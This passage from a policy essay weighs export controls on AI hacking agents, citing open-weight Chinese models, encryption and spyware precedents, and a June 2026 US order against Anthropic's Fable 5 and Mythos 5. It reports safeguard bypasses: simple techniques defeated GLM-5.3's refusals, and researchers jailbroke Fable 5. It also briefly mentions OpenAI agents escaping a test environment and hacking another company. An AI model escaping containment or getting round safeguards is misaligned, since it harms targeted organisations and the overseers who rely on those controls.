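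Z.ai did try to limit misuse by holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe several layers of protection, including screening risky requests and training the model to reject malicious ones. Screening works only while the developer runs the model, and refusals are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but Irregular's run, in which the model never refused, also suggests that refusals are weak.

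Once a model's weights are public, no licence can recall them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". These chokepoints include the next model's weights before the developer publishes them, private versions tuned for attacks, the unpublished tools around a model, and hands-on help for a foreign intelligence service. Hosted access is another, if the law counts it as an export.

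A shortage of advanced chips might also slow the company training the next version of GLM, a Chinese open model, without hindering an attacker who wants to run the current one. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. These attempts did not succeed, and V4-Pro in particular did not get far, but at those prices an attacker can afford to fail many times.

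It is also unclear how much a licence requirement would lengthen the half-year lag, which arose without one. Requiring a licence for Anthropic's models would slow Z.ai only if Z.ai needed something from them, such as answers to train on. If Z.ai is catching up through its own research, the requirement would not delay the open version.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a head start helps defenders. In April 2026 the company gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

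Defenders also need time to patch the flaws they find. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix and normally allows users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details. On that schedule, patching takes about four months, so a four-month lead would be long enough only for flaws reported at the very start. A seven-month lead would give defenders about three months to find and report flaws that could still be patched in time. Many organisations take longer than this, and some devices never get patches.

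A patch can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI agents should make that comparison faster. So the delay mostly protects organisations that install updates promptly, and does much less for a hospital running ten-year-old equipment.

I find, on this evidence, a few months valuable but not obviously a reason for export licensing.

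Anthropic's Glasswing and Z.ai's two-week pause were both voluntary. A licence requirement would matter most for a developer that meant to sell a dangerous model widely and immediately.

### Encryption and spyware as precedents

Licensing works best on goods that officials can count. A state that wants a thousand foreign centrifuges has to get each one across borders, along with spare parts, and inspectors can later compare what they find with what the supplier declared. Blocking half the shipments leaves the state with half the machines. But a single successful copy of a file can be used to make all the others, so blocking half the attempts to copy it achieves almost nothing.

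The American encryption controls of the 1990s ran into this problem. Until the end of 1996, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could freely export few products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995, Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

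Foreigners who wanted stronger encryption than the US export rules allowed could use PGP, a free program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991 and that soon spread overseas. American investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years and brought no charges. Supporters also published the source code in printed books, which the rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe rebuilt a later version of the program by scanning the pages. The US government dropped most of its limits on encryption exports in 2000.

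US export controls on encryption affected the companies that obeyed them. Netscape gave foreign customers a weaker browser for years, so ordinary users had poor protection while anyone who wanted to hide something could download PGP. Anyone can likewise download an open-weight model. But a laboratory needs a great many chips to train a frontier model, whereas a good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics.

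Spyware is a closer precedent for a hosted agent. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware uses, so customers depend on the vendor for new exploits and technical help. A government that stops the vendor from providing these can make spyware that customers already have less effective. Similarly, the supplier of a hosted agent can close a customer's account. An open-weight model needs no such support, although it will fall behind newer models.

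Bromley and Maletta conclude that export controls and sanctions have "yielded significant results" against the spread and misuse of spyware. Licence applications give governments a record of who sells what to whom. Governments can refuse a sale, attach conditions to it, or prosecute a company that sells without permission. In 2016, for example, Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team and made it apply for individual licences to export outside the EU.

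Breaking export controls can lead to criminal charges, but enforcement is slow. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with selling the company's spyware to Turkey without a licence, under a contract from 2015. The company was already insolvent by then. The charges came eight years after the sale, whereas open-weight AI models catch up with closed ones in about half a year.

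Other companies worked around the rules. After reporters exposed the French firm Amesys for supplying surveillance equipment to Gaddafi's Libya, a successor business sold a similar system to Egypt through a company in Dubai. Korzak argues in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (2025) that firms can easily avoid licensing by moving their offices and operations. An AI laboratory would find it harder to move its data centres, but it could move a small team and a copy of the model's weights.

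It is hard to say how much the licensing itself achieved. Bromley and Maletta's conclusion also covers sanctions, and American sanctions can hurt a spyware company even without a Wassenaar control. Their figures on EU licences and denials stop at 2022. Such counts also miss sales companies never proposed because they expected a refusal, and sales they made from elsewhere. Korzak wants governments to collect and publish much better data on applications, approvals and denials. Without that data, "significant results" is a reasonable expert judgment, but not a measurement that can be applied to AI.

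### Acting without Russia's consent

Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so Russia alone can block a new entry on the control list. Bromley and Maletta think the Arrangement has little ability to lead on new controls in the current international climate.

For other technologies, members have avoided this problem by adopting the same controls nationally. In September 2024 BIS imposed controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, among other items, and exempted many exports to countries with equivalent rules. Britain, Japan and several EU states had already taken similar steps. In September 2025 the European Commission added items to the EU list that some members had blocked in the multilateral bodies.

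A separate coalition of 43 states has committed to using export controls against spyware transfers that might enable human rights abuses. Bromley and Maletta calculate that 68% of the companies they identified are in those states, which leaves about 60 elsewhere. Willing governments also have trouble coordinating. Korzak thinks the long gap between European and American adoption of the 2013 entries limited or delayed whatever effect the controls could have had.

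For AI hacking agents, where suppliers are based matters more than how many countries join the controls. Korzak describes Israel's rules on intrusion software as less strict than the 2013 Wassenaar text, but China is the larger gap. A control list shared by the United States and its allies would bind American laboratories, some of which already restrict their strongest models, but not the Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Only the Chinese government can license their exports, and under its October draft a new open-source release would qualify for an automatic licence.

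## What export controls would cost defenders

Defenders need AI hacking agents for much the same reasons that attackers do. A bank checking whether its payment system is safe has to look for flaws, and the surest way to find out whether a flaw matters is to exploit it. Once the bank's programmers write a patch, they run the exploit again to check that it fails. A licence requirement for agents that write exploits would therefore affect the bank's security team as well as its attackers, and many security professionals argue that it would delay the team more than the attackers.

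### Why a licence might delay defenders more

Attack tools often become defensive ones. The security firm SpecterOps built BloodHound partly from PowerView, an older tool that testers used when breaking into Windows networks (SpecterOps, 2026). BloodHound maps the chains of permissions an intruder could follow through a company's network, and defenders use the map to decide which permissions to remove.

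Defenders also need to work quickly across borders. In its 2022 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security called rapid sharing of software and information among the people who fix security flaws "a vital aspect" of international cooperation. A researcher in Boston, for example, may find a flaw that an attacker is already using against a company in Hanoi. If the researcher needs a licence before sending the company an agent, the attack continues while the application is pending. The attacker won't apply for a licence and may already have an open-weight model capable of carrying out the attack.

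This argument is stronger for some abilities than for others. Someone who only wants to patch a program has little use for an agent that hides from monitoring tools or keeps control of a machine for weeks. Penetration testers do need those abilities, because clients pay them to find out how far a real intruder would get. A control limited to stealth and persistence would spare most people who patch software but would still restrict penetration testers.

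### The American order of June 2026

The closest thing to a test came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. After the release, Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws.

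At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A customer later said in a lawsuit that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

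Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, but a letter covering every foreign national in the world was new.

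According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither ground involves the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software. The letter did not assign the models a control-list number, so the department never classified them as "cybersecurity items", the only items License Exception ACE covers. A hospital abroad that could have received a listed hacking tool under ACE could not have received Fable 5 that way. The order is therefore good evidence about sudden controls on a single company, but weaker evidence about a Wassenaar listing, which would come with a definition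 and probably exceptions.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, though he wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought export law fit model weights best, but a control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the letter became public, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay also found it odd that the department had cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict all non-Americans. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

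On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to ask the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order rescinded (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

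On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Organisations named in an annex could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The public still could not use Fable 5, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company had also promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) quickly, dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and help draft a voluntary industry standard.

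No court ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the department could issue a similar one again. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its development team included Canadians working from Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the department's powers and asked the court to strike it down. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

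### The protest and the government's reasons

Within days of the order, more than 50 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw it, and SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* soon reported more than 100 signatories. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the effort, and the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and Matthew Green signed. Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* quotes their argument that any model meant to write secure code must be able to recognise insecure code. They also wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". Not all of the signatories opposed regulation, but they wanted any rules to rest on scientific tests, go through a democratic rule-making process, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict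 no more than public safety required.

Katie Moussouris, who signed the letter, had the most direct experience of the earlier fight over Wassenaar. She served on the American expert group that renegotiated the intrusion-software controls, and Anthropic had privately shown her the research behind the order. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she argues that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the patches every day, and she thinks nobody can remove the model's ability to do this work without making it worse at repairs. She compares the order with the 2013 Wassenaar text, which also threatened defensive work by accident.

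Her comparison can also support the other side, because negotiators eventually fixed the 2013 text. But the fix took four years, and open-weight models catch up in about half a year, so a control with a similar mistake could still be in force after any reason for it had gone.

The government gave a very different account. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if researchers in America could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

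Loveless, writing as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive. She argues that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, they should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, agreed that some circumstances might justify restricting exports of frontier models, but said the government needed clear rules and consistent standards, which he thought it lacked here.

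Stopping first is sensible when the danger is serious and a pause would reduce it, but the public evidence suggests that this pause reduced it very little. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. None of those models was under a similar order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the open letter made much the same claim, and the government published no evidence against it.

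The protesters' case also has a weakness. If other models could do what Fable 5 did, defenders who lost Fable 5 could switch to those models and lose little. Mythos 5 was harder to replace. In Axios's *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. Before 12 June, vetted defenders had that ability and most attackers did not. The order therefore probably harmed defence mostly by cutting off Mythos 5, although officials acted because of a problem with Fable 5's safeguards.

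### What anyone has measured

Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks, and even the favoured users of Mythos 5 lost access for two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had only just secured access to Mythos 5 when the order arrived, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

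The damage to security is a prediction, since nobody appears to have counted the flaws defenders missed in those weeks or the patches that came late. The German Marshall Fund says the average time to fix a flaw fell by about 47% in 2025 as AI scanning spread. Other causes may have contributed, and the figure can't show how much harm a short loss of two models would do. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners could produce a better estimate by comparing the flaws they reported before, during and after the shutdown.

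There is even less evidence of a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful work because they fear breaking the rules. The hundreds of comments on the 2015 proposal were mostly forecasts about a rule that never took effect. Companies and researchers still report uncertainty about the rules, which makes a chilling effect likely, but it is hard to study because people rarely record decisions to drop a project or stop writing to a colleague.

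The order also continued to hinder defenders after it ended. Anthropic admits that its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. She adds that every American AI developer now has a reason to make its safeguards too sensitive, to avoid a similar order.

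Her complaint is reasonable, though it is hard to say how large the problem is. Anthropic had warned at launch that the original safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests. The order made this worse, but the company has not said by how much. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the flaws in the Amazon report. A programmer will therefore usually still get an answer, though it may be less capable.

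### One agent and three customers

Supporters of controls can reply that well-written exceptions would avoid most of these burdens. License Exception ACE is the obvious one to consider. Suppose an American company sells an AI agent for penetration testing that customers install on their own servers. The agent writes and delivers exploits, then controls the machines it breaks into while evading monitoring tools, so it counts as 4D004 software. It has no working encryption, because encryption would put it under other rules.

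The first customer is a car-parts manufacturer in Germany, which is outside country group D. The others are in Vietnam, which BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists in group D:1. The table applies the exception as it stands in the eCFR, assuming that all the customers will test only their own systems.

| Customer | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer in Germany | No | ACE covers private firms outside groups D:1 and D:5 |
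| Software company in Vietnam | Usually | ACE covers it only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Tax authority in Vietnam | Yes | ACE excludes government users in group D, even during an incident |

The German sale is easy to license, and most sales to allied countries would be too. For these exports, the fear that licensing would paralyse defenders looks exaggerated.

The Vietnamese software company is the hardest to classify. Its purpose is defensive, since it wants to find flaws in its own products before attackers do. But the Bureau of Industry and Security says that improving a customer's general security does not qualify as disclosure or incident response. In the same guidance, it says that exercises to find and remedy exploitable flaws could qualify, and that product developers may be among the eligible recipients. So a careful exporter would apply for a licence.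 A Vietnamese bank could buy the same agent without one, because ACE treats banks more favourably.

The tax authority needs a licence however urgent its problem is, and a state-owned electricity company would need one too. A public hospital would not, because the definition of a government user excludes medical institutions.

Licence requirements can change even when the agent and the customer stay the same. In July 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) removed the United Arab Emirates from groups D:3 and D:4 to give it better access to sensitive American technology. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that this also made more of the ACE licence exception available, although BIS did not highlight this. An Emirati ministry that needed a licence for the agent in June may no longer need one.

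The exceptions also assume that people are doing the work and sharing what they find. BIS tells exporters of training to ask who will receive it and how they will use it. Those questions make sense for an engineer who emails a colleague about one flaw. An agent might test 500 programs overnight, many of them written by outsiders, and confirm dozens of flaws before anyone reads its report. The Vietnamese company can fix its own code but not a library maintained by a volunteer in Brazil. It is unclear whether the whole job would count as disclosure or only the part that ends with a report to someone who can write the patch.

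ACE's purpose test has a similar gap. It works for a customer who plans an unauthorised attack, but less well for an honest customer whose agent exceeds its instructions. The German Marshall Fund mentions a recent incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked another company. An exporter that knows agents sometimes do this might wonder whether it has "reason to know" of unauthorised use, which would rule out the exception.

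A better exception would apply to any private customer using an agent to test systems the customer owns or has permission to test, and would require the agent to keep logs and stay within a fixed list of targets. This would cover the Vietnamese software company. Someone would still have to check the permission, because the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 had claimed to be doing authorised tests.

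Even the best exception in a control list doesn't help defenders if the government bypasses the list, as it did in June. A new Wassenaar entry would protect defenders from unexpected controls only if governments also agreed not to control the same agents by private letter.

### Access for vetted defenders

Vetting would let a supplier or a government approve an organisation once, instead of reviewing each export to it. Project Glasswing works this way, with Anthropic choosing the partners. The government approved the organisations under the June exemption, and the approval also covered their foreign employees, so a security team with members from ten countries could go back to work without ten deemed-export decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

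The two approaches differ most in how they treat defenders the government doesn't know about. ACE allows an export unless the customer falls into an excluded group, so a small German manufacturer qualifies even if no US official has heard of it. An approved list excludes that manufacturer until someone adds it. Anthropic described the organisations approved on 26 June as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. When the controls ended four days later, the company was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

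Moussouris expects that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. A large bank can meet a supplier's security requirements and has staff to handle the application. A town's water company may lack both the staff and the contacts, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may not belong to any organisation that could apply. In August 2026, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that hospitals and water treatment plants were at risk and that defenders had only a "limited window" to prepare. SpecterOps signed the letter and wants advanced AI to reach more defenders. The gap they describe is real, though both companies stand to gain from wider use of such tools.

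Wider access makes vetting less reliable, since each new organisation is another place where an attacker could steal an account. A supplier could reduce that risk by keeping the model on its own servers, recording what it does and letting small organisations test only systems they have shown they own. That last restriction would suit a water company better than a volunteer whose software library runs on thousands of other people's machines.
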